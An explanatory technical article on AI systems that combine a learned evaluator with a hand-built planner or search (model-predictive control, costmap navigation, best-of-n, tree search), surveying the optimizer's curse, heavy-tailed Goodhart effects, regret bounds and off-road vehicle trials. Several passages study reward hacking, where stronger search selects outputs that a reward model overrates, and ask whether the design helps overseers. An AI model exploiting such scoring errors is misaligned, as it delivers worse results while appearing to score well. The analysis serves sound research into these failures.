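# Separating learned evaluators from hand-built planners and search

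## How a learned evaluator and a hand-built optimizer work together

Many AI systems that choose among options divide the work between two parts. The evaluator learns from data to score each option, and the optimizer, a hand-written procedure, searches for the option with the best score. A robot on rough ground may use a neural network to rate how hard each patch of terrain is to cross and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm to pick the route. A chatbot may draft sixteen answers to a question, score them with a second network that learned from human preferences, and return the highest-scoring one. Chess programs have always followed much the same plan.

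### The common scheme

Two further parts usually complete the arrangement. A proposer supplies the candidates: it may be a random sampler, a list of legal moves or a language model. A world model, where there is one, predicts what each candidate would lead to. The evaluator scores the prediction, and the optimizer returns the candidate with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} V(M(s, a))$$

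Here $s$ is the current situation, $A$ is the set of candidates from the proposer, and $a$ is one candidate. $M(s, a)$ is the outcome that the world model predicts if the system does $a$ in $s$, and $V$ is the evaluator's score for that outcome. "Arg max" means "the $a$ that makes the following quantity largest", so $a^*$ is the option the system takes. The optimizer ranks options by $V$ alone. The formula does not include an option's true value, meaning how good it really is by the designers' standard.

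Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, built a small system whose parts are easy to tell apart. A ball sits in one of two rooms joined by a single doorway and has to reach the spot shown in a goal picture. An image network turns each picture into an embedding, a long array of numbers. A learned world model predicts how an action will change the embedding. The search uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the few that score best, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again. The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted final embedding and the goal picture's embedding, so lower is better. The system executes the first action of the chosen sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

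With this score, the ball reached the goal in 27 of 50 trials. Similarity between pictures was a poor guide to distance, because a ball just across the wall from the goal can look nearly right while the only legal route runs back through the doorway. Where the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, the planner succeeded in 4 of 23 trials. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then added a small correction network to the scoring step. They trained it mainly on the order of the pictures in runs that had reached the goal, so that later pictures would generally be rated closer to the goal than earlier ones. With the same world model, search settings, starting points and goals, the system succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, including 22 of the 23 blocked ones. In a second task, a U-shaped maze, success rose from 41 to 48 out of 50. These are toy problems with two position coordinates, but only the evaluator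 changed, so the improvement can be attributed to it.

The other possible fix was more search. A path through the doorway worsens the original score before improving it, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead rejects it. A longer horizon can reveal the benefit of the detour, but the planner then has many more sequences to search, and prediction errors accumulate with every step.

### The alternative: one trained policy

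Here, a policy is a function that maps observations directly to actions. Engineers usually make one by training a network until its actions earn high scores, then running the network by itself. Training may have involved an evaluator, but at run time the network does not compare options, and whatever it has learned about good and bad outcomes is mixed with everything else in its weights. An engineer could not repeat the ball experiment on such a system because it has no separate score to replace.

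*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search with language models, distinguishes reinforcement learning from search by how each uses rewards. Reinforcement learning uses them to make lasting changes to the model's parameters, while search uses them to guide work on one problem and leaves the parameters unchanged.

In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas (2024) distinguishes two algorithms, "off-line training" and "on-line play", which engineers can often design independently of each other. His main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and other games. Training gives AlphaZero a position evaluator and a policy that can choose a move instantly, but the policy's moves are too inaccurate to play directly. AlphaZero instead searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It plays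 much better this way, but each decision takes more computation than the single network pass needed to use the policy alone.

### Reward, value and cost

Scores have several names. A reward measures how good a single step is, and a value is the total reward to expect from a given state onwards. A step can have high value without earning any reward. For example, the ball's first move towards the doorway earns nothing and may take it further from the goal, but it has high value because of where it leads. A cost is a score with the sign reversed. Control engineers and roboticists mostly minimise costs, while people who work on games and language models mostly maximise rewards or values.

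Rewards and values often appear together in one rule. In Bertsekas's notation, a planner that looks one step ahead picks the action $u$ that attains

$$\min_{u} \left\{ g(x, u) + \alpha \tilde{J}(f(x, u)) \right\}$$

where $x$ is the current state, $g(x, u)$ is the cost of the step itself, $f(x, u)$ is the next state according to the model, and $\alpha$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can give later costs less weight. $\tilde{J}$ approximates the total cost still to come. The step cost $g$ is commonly hand-written and $\tilde{J}$ is commonly learned. To look further ahead, the planner adds up the step costs along a longer sequence and applies $\tilde{J}$ only at the end. Hatch and Boots, in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, explain why robots need that final term: a controller that counts only the costs inside a short horizon makes myopic decisions.

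If exact step costs cover most of a plan, a mistake in $\tilde{J}$ affects only the rest. A system that picks among finished answers has no step costs, so its choice depends entirely on the learned score. Language-model researchers loosely call that scorer a reward model, since a finished answer has no later steps and its reward equals its value. The two can differ for unfinished answers. Wei and colleagues distinguish process reward models, which score intermediate steps of reasoning, from outcome reward models, which score only the end result.

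### Four designs

**Costmap navigation.** A costmap is a grid over the ground that stores the cost of crossing each cell. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory et al., 2026) trains a network to produce one from satellite images, aerial laser measurements and public map data. Much of the supervision comes from 1,130 km of GPS tracks, with driven ground treated as passable and all other ground as unknown rather than impassable. The network gives each cell a traversability $T$ between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula, $C = 1 - T$, converts this to a cost. A standard algorithm then lists the lowest-cost routes to the goal, and a second hand-written planner steers the robot along the chosen route and around nearby obstacles. If something unmapped blocks the way, the software adds a patch of high cost to the grid and searches again, without retraining the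 network.

In **model-predictive control (MPC)**, the controller plans a short sequence of actions with a model, executes the first part, observes the result and plans again. The ball's planner worked this way. CEM and model-predictive path integral control (MPPI) are two common search methods. Both draw random variations on a plan, but MPPI averages all of them, with weights that shrink exponentially as the cost rises. For one set of robot-arm tasks, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports 15 rounds of 300 candidate sequences, or 4,500 scored plans before the arm moves. The best 10 candidates in each round shape the next. On a navigation task in the same work, a single round of 120 candidates was enough.

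**Best-of-n.** A language model draws $n$ answers to a prompt $x$, and the system returns the answer $y$ with the highest reward $r(x, y)$. The system needs no world model, because the answer itself is the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, describes the reward model in this role as a reranker rather than a training objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that every answer this simple optimizer returns is one the language model could have produced unaided. Raising $n$ makes rarer answers more likely to appear among the draws. The same method works on robots, where a learned policy proposes candidate movements from camera images and instructions.

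**Tree search** builds candidates piece by piece, as moves in a game or steps in a proof. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known version, mostly explores branches that have scored well so far, but also tries branches it has explored less, and it passes the score of each new endpoint back up the tree. For mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues give typical settings of 16 to 128 rollouts (trial continuations) and a depth of 8 to 20 steps.

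| Design | Learned part | Hand-written part | What the search ranges over | Setting that raises search pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costmap navigation | Cost of each cell of ground | Shortest-path algorithm; often a local planner too | Routes across a grid | Larger or finer grid; more alternative routes |
| Model-predictive control | Goal cost or value; often the world model | Sampling and refitting of plans (CEM, MPPI) | Short sequences of actions | More samples, more rounds, longer horizon |
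| Best-of-n | Reward model; also the language model that proposes | Rule that returns the top score | Complete answers | Larger $n$ |
| Tree search | Value network or process reward model; often the proposer | Rules for expanding branches and passing scores back | Sequences of moves or reasoning steps | More rollouts, greater depth or width |

Search pressure, in the last column, means how hard the optimizer searches. The costmap row differs slightly from the others. Sampling methods return the best candidate they happen to have drawn, but a complete shortest-path search already finds the best route on its grid, so it can search harder only if the grid has more cells.

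### How partial the separation is

Costmap navigation is the closest fit to the description of a learned evaluator paired with a readable, hand-written search. In the other systems, most of the other components also involve learning. The ball's planner relied on a learned world model, so an error in its plans could come from a bad prediction as easily as from a bad score. In best-of-n, the language model that writes the candidates is by far the largest learned component, and the hand-written part fits on one line. Wei and colleagues describe RAP, a method in which a single language model proposes reasoning steps, predicts their results and supplies the rewards.

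The optimizer can be partly learned too. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares several planners, including one in which a network takes the costs of MPPI's sampled plans as input and corrects the update that MPPI would have made. The evaluator's training can also depend on the planner. Some earlier costmap methods learned their costs by passing error signals back through the planner, which ties the costmap to planners of that kind; Viswanath and colleagues kept the planner out of training partly to avoid this. Some evaluators keep changing after training. The off-road system in *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) adjusts its value function during deployment to match the costs it encounters. Designers can also feed the results of search back into training, as AlphaZero's did with games it played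 against itself, so that a policy gradually learns to produce results that once required search.

The evaluator isn't always learned, either. Hatch and Boots took their value function from a conventional path planner. While searching for a path, such a planner builds a tree of routes back from the goal and records the remaining distance from each point on the tree. They used those distances as the final cost in an MPPI controller.

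### Shannon's chess program

The basic design predates working machine learning. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) noted that perfect play by exhaustive calculation would require examining about $10^{120}$ variations, and he proposed a rough scoring function $f(P)$ for a position $P$ instead. It counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, took off half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth for each available move, then subtracted the opponent's total. The machine would choose the move $M$ that maximises $f(MP)$, the score of the position after the move. To look further ahead, it would assume that the opponent chooses the reply that minimises the score. Shannon used separate subprograms to compute $f$ and to do the maximising and minimising.

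Shannon also saw that the coefficients in $f$ affect the machine's style of play, while the depth of calculation affects its strength. He identified a class of positions in which $f$ is wrong. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, White is a queen ahead for one move, and a program playing White that applied $f$ there would badly overrate its position. Shannon proposed fixing this in the search by continuing each line until the position is quiet and only then applying $f$.

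Shannon set the numbers in $f$ by hand. He took the piece values from accepted chess maxims, while the half point and the tenth were his own rough estimates. He considered a higher-level program that would adjust the numbers based on game results, but thought the methods of the time were not very practical. In the 1990s the backgammon program TD-Gammon used a trained neural network as its evaluator, and AlphaZero later combined a trained network with far longer lookahead. Bertsekas argues that these programs and modern MPC have nearly the same architecture, a limited lookahead with an approximate score at the end.

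One question about all these designs is whether separating the evaluator from the optimizer helps an overseer. Mylonas and Spyropoulos could plot their score for every position of the ball and see where it was wrong, and Shannon could read his coefficients directly. A reward model for arbitrary text can't be inspected in either way. Shannon also remarked that a designer could in principle calculate the machine's move in any position, but would never have the time.

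The other question is when more search makes up for the evaluator's errors and when it makes their effects worse. Bertsekas has grounds for thinking that search corrects the errors, because under certain conditions, with an exact model, a long enough lookahead gives the best possible decisions however poor the evaluator's score at the end of the lookahead is. Experiments with robot policies point the opposite way. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the more candidates the system compared, the more it tended to choose ones the evaluator had overrated.

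## What can be proved about maximising an imperfect evaluator

An optimizer that returns the top-scored option tends to return one that the evaluator has overrated, even if the evaluator's errors average out to zero. In mild cases, the chosen option is less good than its score suggests, but searching more widely still improves the result. In bad cases, the search gains nothing or does worse than a random pick. Which case occurs depends mostly on how the errors are distributed, especially among the few options with the highest scores.

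### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for decision analysts, who estimate the worth of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three projects are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a client who takes it at face value will on average get 0.85 less than expected.

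The disappointment shrinks when the projects differ more in true value, because the analyst then usually picks the one that is truly best. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* that article gives figures for three projects with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are three units apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original article gave the average disappointment in the first case as only 0.22.

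An optimizer usually compares far more than three options. Let $V$ be an option's true value, $X$ the evaluator's error and $U = V + X$ the score, and let $V$ and $X$ be independent standard normals. Merit and luck then contribute equally to a high score, and the expected true value of an option with score $u$ is $u/2$. Standard results on the largest of $n$ normal draws give these averages:

| Options compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value among the options | Regret |
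|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Regret is the true value lost by taking the chosen option instead of the best one. As the number of options grows, regret rises, and so does the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value. But the chosen option's true value also rises, so a designer with this evaluator should search as widely as the computing budget allows and not trust the chosen option's score.

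Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which treats each estimate as evidence and combines it with what was known beforehand. In the example, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the order of the options, and therefore the choice, the same. The adjustment changes the choice only if the evaluator is less reliable for some options than for others. For instance, a score of 4 with an error variance of 9 shrinks to 0.4, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, so the second option now ranks higher. To adjust scores this way, a designer has to know where the evaluator is unreliable.

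### Heavy-tailed errors

The even split between merit and luck is peculiar to the example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined what happens when large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

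Financial returns are a familiar example. Kwa and colleagues model optimisation as accepting only options whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition), and the true value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. They prove that

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \geq t] = E[V].$$

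The right-hand side is the average value of an option picked at random, so in the limit selection adds no value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

This happens because, when an error is heavy-tailed, a large error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one. Suppose $\Pr(X > x)$ is proportional to $1/x^3$ for an error $X$. To score above 100, an option worth 0 needs an error above 100, and an option worth 1 needs an error above 99. The first event is 97% as likely as the second, so a score above 100 is almost no evidence that the option is any good. By contrast, a standard normal error is about 290 times less likely to exceed 6 than to exceed 5, so an option worth 1 is much more likely than an option worth 0 to reach a very high score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent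 of true value, its tail falls faster than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, then the expected true value of the selected options grows without limit as the required score rises.

The effect of maximising an imperfect evaluator depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to that of the true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes. Optimisation stays useful if the true values have the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

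#### What happens at a finite number of candidates

Limits leave open what happens at the sample sizes people use. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with an exact formula for best-of-n. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers whose score stands at quantile $u$, so that $u = 0.99$ marks the start of the top 1%. The expected true value of the returned answer is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

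The weight $n u^{n-1}$ shifts towards the highest scores as $n$ grows. At $n = 64$, about half of it falls on the top 1% of scores and nearly all the rest on the next 9%. Best-of-64 therefore depends on how good the top-scored answers are, and hardly at all on how accurately the evaluator scores the lower 90%. A fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until $n$ is roughly $1/\delta$.

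Gui and colleagues derive three outcomes for best-of-n when true values lie within a fixed range and errors are independent. With normal errors, the true value of the selected answer approaches the best possible value as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off above the value of an average answer. With heavier-tailed errors, it eventually returns to that average. In their simulations with Student-t errors, whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase, the true value rose and then fell within 512 samples for 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 samples, although the theorem guarantees that it falls later. A designer who sees the true value rise up to some $n$ therefore can't infer that a larger $n$ is safe.

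All of this assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which is doubtful for a learned evaluator. Gui and colleagues also consider normal errors whose spread depends on the true value. If the spread is largest for the worst options, the highest scores come from those options, and best-of-n ends up worse than a random pick. In one simulated failure of this kind the evaluator's rank accuracy was still 0.83. Kwa and colleagues give a milder example in which true values are standard normal, errors are normal with variance 4 for options worth between −1 and 1, and all other options get exact scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet a very high score almost always belongs to one of the mediocre options, so the expected true value can't grow beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the normal tail slightly favours the better of the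 mediocre options, which takes it to 1.)

Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. This is indirect evidence about the errors, because they measured only the distribution of scores, and sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail. Other researchers had found that true quality falls when a system optimises small reward models too hard. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those models depend on the true value, in which case the reassuring theorem would not apply.

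Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence, by giving extremely high-scoring answers a small extra share of the probability. Best-of-n can't do this, because it raises no answer's probability more than $n$-fold. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for tails that fall like $e^{-x^\theta}$, the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. This limits how inflated the winning score can get, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the answer's true value, and it doesn't cover heavier power-law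 tails such as $1/x^3$.

### The largest error among the candidates

One guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of errors. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, state it for a planner that minimises a predicted cost. Let $\hat{D}(u)$ be the predicted cost of plan $u$ and $D(u)$ its true cost. The planner executes $\hat{u}$, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, while $u^*$ is the candidate with the lowest true cost. Let $g$ be the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the candidates. Then

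$$D(\hat{u}) \;\leq\; \hat{D}(\hat{u}) + g \;\leq\; \hat{D}(u^*) + g \;\leq\; D(u^*) + 2g.$$

The first and last steps use the definition of $g$. The middle step holds because $\hat{u}$ has the lowest predicted cost. So the planner's regret is at most $2g$. No smaller multiple of $g$ is enough in general. Suppose one route truly costs 10, another truly costs 14, and both have a predicted cost of 12. The largest gap, $g$, is then 2, and the planner may take the worse route, with a regret of 4.

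$g$ is a maximum over everything the planner considers, but developers normally measure an average over held-out data. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and the lowest true cost is 1. The predictions are exact except for one plan, which has a true cost of 100 and a predicted cost of 0. The average error is only 0.1, but the planner chooses that plan, whose true cost is 99 higher than that of the best plan.

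The problem gets worse when the candidates differ from the training data. You et al. show that if no state is more than $k$ times as frequent during planning as in the data, the mean squared prediction error during planning is at most $k$ times the error on the data. If the candidates reach states absent from the data, no such $k$ exists, and a model can have zero error on all its data but an arbitrarily large error on the plan that the planner executes. Planning tends to reach such states because the optimizer tries action sequences that nobody recorded.

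The direction of the error matters as well. You and colleagues use the word "hole" for a plan with a low predicted cost and a high true cost, and split the regret accordingly:

$$D(\hat{u}) - D(u^*) \;\leq\; \big[\hat{D}(u^*) - D(u^*)\big] + \text{depth of the deepest hole}.$$

They conclude that only underestimated costs do harm. This is slightly too strong, because the term in brackets is positive when the model overestimates the cost of the best plan. But that error does little harm if another plan is nearly as good. In the example of the 1,000 plans, overestimating the cost of the best one by 100 would only make the planner choose the second best. An underestimate can do harm whichever candidate it affects, because a thorough search will find that plan and the planner will execute it.

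#### The experiment with learned world models

You and colleagues tested whether average prediction error is a guide to success in practice. They trained world models for two simulated tasks, navigating between two rooms and pushing a T-shaped block into place. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 samples per round and a horizon of five steps. For each task they compared training on single-step predictions with training on multi-step predictions, and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

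On the pushing task, the three single-step models had almost the same prediction loss on held-out data, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between held-out loss and success was 0.024. You et al. also measured how well each model predicted the states its own planner could reach, and this score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success. Within one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss succeeded in 90% of trials, while the one before it succeeded in 98%. Multi-step training raised average success on the pushing task from 84.7% to 91.3% and made almost no difference on the navigation task.

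Twelve trained models are a small sample for estimating a correlation, and one weak seed accounts for part of the difference on the pushing task. You and colleagues also report that choosing models by their score on planner-reachable states did no better than choosing them by measured success. The experiment is stronger evidence that held-out error is a poor guide to how well a planner will do than it is for any replacement measure.

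The errors in this experiment came from the world model. The planner's cost was the distance between the predicted final embedding and the goal's embedding, and the "true" cost was the distance between the embedding that would actually result and the goal's. This distance can itself be a bad measure of success, as it was for the ball behind the wall. The inequality also holds if $D$ is the cost by the designers' own standard, in which case $g$ includes the evaluator's errors as well as the world model's.

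Worst-case bounds can also be very loose. In a synthetic system with known errors, You et al. computed a more detailed bound of 564 for a planner whose actual regret was 11.9.

### Best-of-n and coverage

In best-of-n, average error does provide a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. The language model generates the candidates, so developers can test the reward model on the same distribution. Selection makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely, so if the reward model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary answers, it is at most $n\varepsilon^2$ on returned ones. The typical error on a returned answer is therefore at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

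A single bad answer can show how the guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. Suppose a language model writes a certain worthless answer with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores it above every other answer. Best-of-n returns this answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. That is 1% for $n = 10$, 9.5% for $n = 100$ and 63% for $n = 1{,}000$. An error of 1 in this answer's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error, and a test set of 500 random answers has a 61% chance of not containing the answer at all.

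A small $n$ avoids such answers but also misses rare good ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off using the notion of coverage. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the language model writes answer $y$, and let $\pi^*$ be some better distribution over answers that the system tries to match. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

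If the language model answers correctly one time in five, and $\pi^*$ is the same model restricted to its correct answers, then $C = 5$. If the model writes the only good answer once in a thousand attempts, then $C = 1{,}000$. Despite the name, a larger coefficient means worse coverage.

Huang and colleagues first prove a limit on every possible method of choosing an answer from samples, scores and the model's own probabilities. However much computation the method uses, there are cases in which its regret is at least

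$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \varepsilon^2}.$$

For example, with $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the unavoidable loss is 0.125. Intuitively, rare good answers contribute little to the average error, so a reward model can score all of them wrongly and still test well.

Best-of-n has its own, worse limits. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that its regret is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

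when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $n$ is large enough relative to $C$. The first term is the risk of never drawing a good answer, and the second is the risk of drawing an overrated one. They also construct cases in which the regret really does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Even with the best choice of $n$, some cases leave a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where the general limit for the same coverage is of order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ that is the difference between about 0.01 and about 0.001. The designer has only one setting, $n$, to control both risks. (Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm with a second setting, whose guarantee doesn't deteriorate as $n$ grows.)

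Huang and colleagues built these cases to be as bad as possible, so the bounds limit what anyone can guarantee but don't predict how a typical reward model will behave. The disadvantage disappears, and well-tuned best-of-n matches the general limit, under a stricter condition called "uniform" coverage, which limits the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for every answer and not just on average. Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio to be far greater than the average for open-ended text.

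### A more favourable result for win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n than the earlier analysis did. They show that no method using the same samples and scores can guarantee substantially better results than best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. Block is also an author of the earlier analysis, and the two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

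| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate: how often the returned answer beats an ordinary one, with ties counting half |
| Measure of the evaluator's error | Mean squared difference from the true reward | How often the evaluator misorders two ordinary answers |
| Measure of coverage | Average probability ratio, $C$ | Share of $\pi^*$ in excess of $M$ times the model's own probability |
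| Best-of-n with the best $n$ | Can fall short of the general limit | Matches the general limit up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-n with too large an $n$ | Overrated answers take over | Overrated answers take over |

The changes fit the way developers work. People who label training data usually compare two answers and don't put a number on either. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error a great deal and leaves the answer that best-of-n returns unchanged, so squared error is an odd yardstick for this optimizer. Writing $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ for the rate of misordered pairs and $\mathcal{E}_M$ for the excess share in the table, Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most about

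$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_n,$$

again leaving out constants and logarithms. They then show that every method faces cases with a loss of the same form, at the best value of $n$. The two analyses agree when answers are simply right or wrong, as in many mathematics problems, because average reward and win rate then amount to the same thing. In that setting tuned best-of-n is optimal on either account.

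The two results differ because of rare answers of exceptional quality. Huang and colleagues' hardest cases depend on such answers, and missing one can greatly reduce average reward while hardly affecting win rate. The favourable result is of limited use to an overseer because win rate also ignores how bad a losing answer is. An answer slightly worse than an ordinary one and an answer that does serious harm each count as one loss, so a system can have an excellent win rate and still return a dangerous answer once in a thousand times.

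Sriraman and Block also offer a simple way to stop the damage from a large $n$. The system draws $n$ answers, keeps the top-scored fraction $1/M$ and returns one of those at random. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $M = 50$, it picks at random from the top 20. The loss in win rate is then at most about

$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{n},$$

which doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. The worthless answer with probability 0.001 would come back about 5% of the time, compared with 63% for plain best-of-1,000. The price is that an exceptionally good answer has no better chance than the other 19. The designer also still has to choose $M$, and the right value depends on an error rate that is hard to measure. Sriraman and Block themselves expect plain best-of-n to remain the standard method where users don't need performance that holds up at any $n$.

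### Longer horizons in model-predictive control

Drawing more answers gives the reward model more chances to make a serious mistake. A longer horizon in model-predictive control can work the other way, because calculated rewards replace part of the learned estimate. The planner scores a plan of $H$ steps as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H \hat{V}(s_H),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $\hat{V}(s_H)$ is the learned value of the state where the plan ends. Suppose that the model of the world and the step rewards are exact. Only the last term can then be wrong, and if $\hat{V}$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, no plan's score is off by more than $\gamma^H \varepsilon$. By the same argument as for You and colleagues' planner, a single plan loses at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$.

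Adding up the losses over time gives the bound in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018):

$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{2\gamma^H \varepsilon}{1 - \gamma^H}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is about 19 for a horizon of 10 steps and 1.2 for a horizon of 100. Its denominator comes from counting one loss every $H$ steps, which fits a controller that carries out its whole plan before making another. Model-predictive controllers usually replan after every action and can in the worst case lose $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ each time. The denominator is then $1 - \gamma$, and the two figures become about 181 and 73. In both cases the bound shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, and in this sense enough lookahead makes up for a poor evaluator.

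The proof needs an exact model, and it needs an optimizer that really finds the best plan of $H$ steps, which sampling methods can't promise. *Model Predictive Actor-Critic* (2021) adds a term for an imperfect model:

$$\frac{2\gamma^H \varepsilon_V}{1 - \gamma^H} + r_{\max}\,\frac{1 - \gamma^H}{1 - \gamma}\,\varepsilon_f$$

Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest error in the value function, $\varepsilon_f$ is the model's error and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. As the horizon grows, the first term falls and the second rises, so the planner depends less on the evaluator and more on the world model. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound with the same pattern and points out that designers usually know neither error, so they can't calculate the best horizon. Its method mixes the learned value into the estimate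 at every step instead of only at the end.

When the model is good, the benefit appears in practice. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares two learned value functions, one of them trained directly on 100,000 trajectories from a reference controller. With both, lengthening the horizon at test time brought the controller's cost closer to that of an ideal controller with an unlimited horizon. There is less reason for confidence with a learned world model, because longer plans have more opportunities to reach states missing from the training data, where $\varepsilon_f$ may be large without raising the held-out error.

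## Field trials of robots and vehicles that plan over learned costs

A planner's guarantees depend on the largest error in its scores, which nobody can measure on open ground. Engineers instead send a vehicle around a course and count how often a person has to take over. In such trials, vehicles planning over learned costs have got through snow, tall grass and woodland. Planners have also sometimes chosen a route because the evaluator underestimated its cost, as the proofs lead us to expect.

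### From sensor data to motor commands

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, ran a typical system on a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle (ATV). It repeats five steps:

1. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, and software merges successive scans into one cloud of points.
2. The software lays a grid of half-metre cells over the 80 m by 80 m around the vehicle. It computes 12 numbers for each cell, including height, slope, roughness and whether the scanner has seen the cell at all.
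3. A neural network converts these numbers into one cost per cell.
4. The planner (MPPI) draws 512 variations on its current plan and uses a simple model of the vehicle to predict where each would lead over the next nine seconds.
5. The vehicle starts to carry out the resulting plan, and the loop begins again with a fresh map and the old plan as a starting point.

The planner scores a path $\tau$ by

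$$J(\tau) = \sum_i C(x_i) + \kappa\,\lVert x_T - x_g \rVert,$$

where $C(x_i)$ is the learned cost of the cell at each position along the path, $x_T$ is the end of the path, $x_g$ is the goal and $\kappa$ is a weight. The second term is hand-written and pulls the vehicle towards the goal.

Longer routes usually also need a coarse route planner, as in the system of Viswanath and colleagues. Zucker and Bagnell point out in *Reinforcement Planning* that the coarse planner's costs are not what the designers really care about. The designers' actual goal may be easy to write down as a reward, such as 100 dollars for arriving, minus 100,000 dollars for an unrecoverable failure and minus one cent for every time step. But a planner that treats the vehicle as a point on a grid can't optimise such a reward directly, so engineers give it a surrogate cost and adjust this until the vehicle drives well.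 The cost of a single cell is therefore hard to check, because the real test is whether the planner's routes are good.

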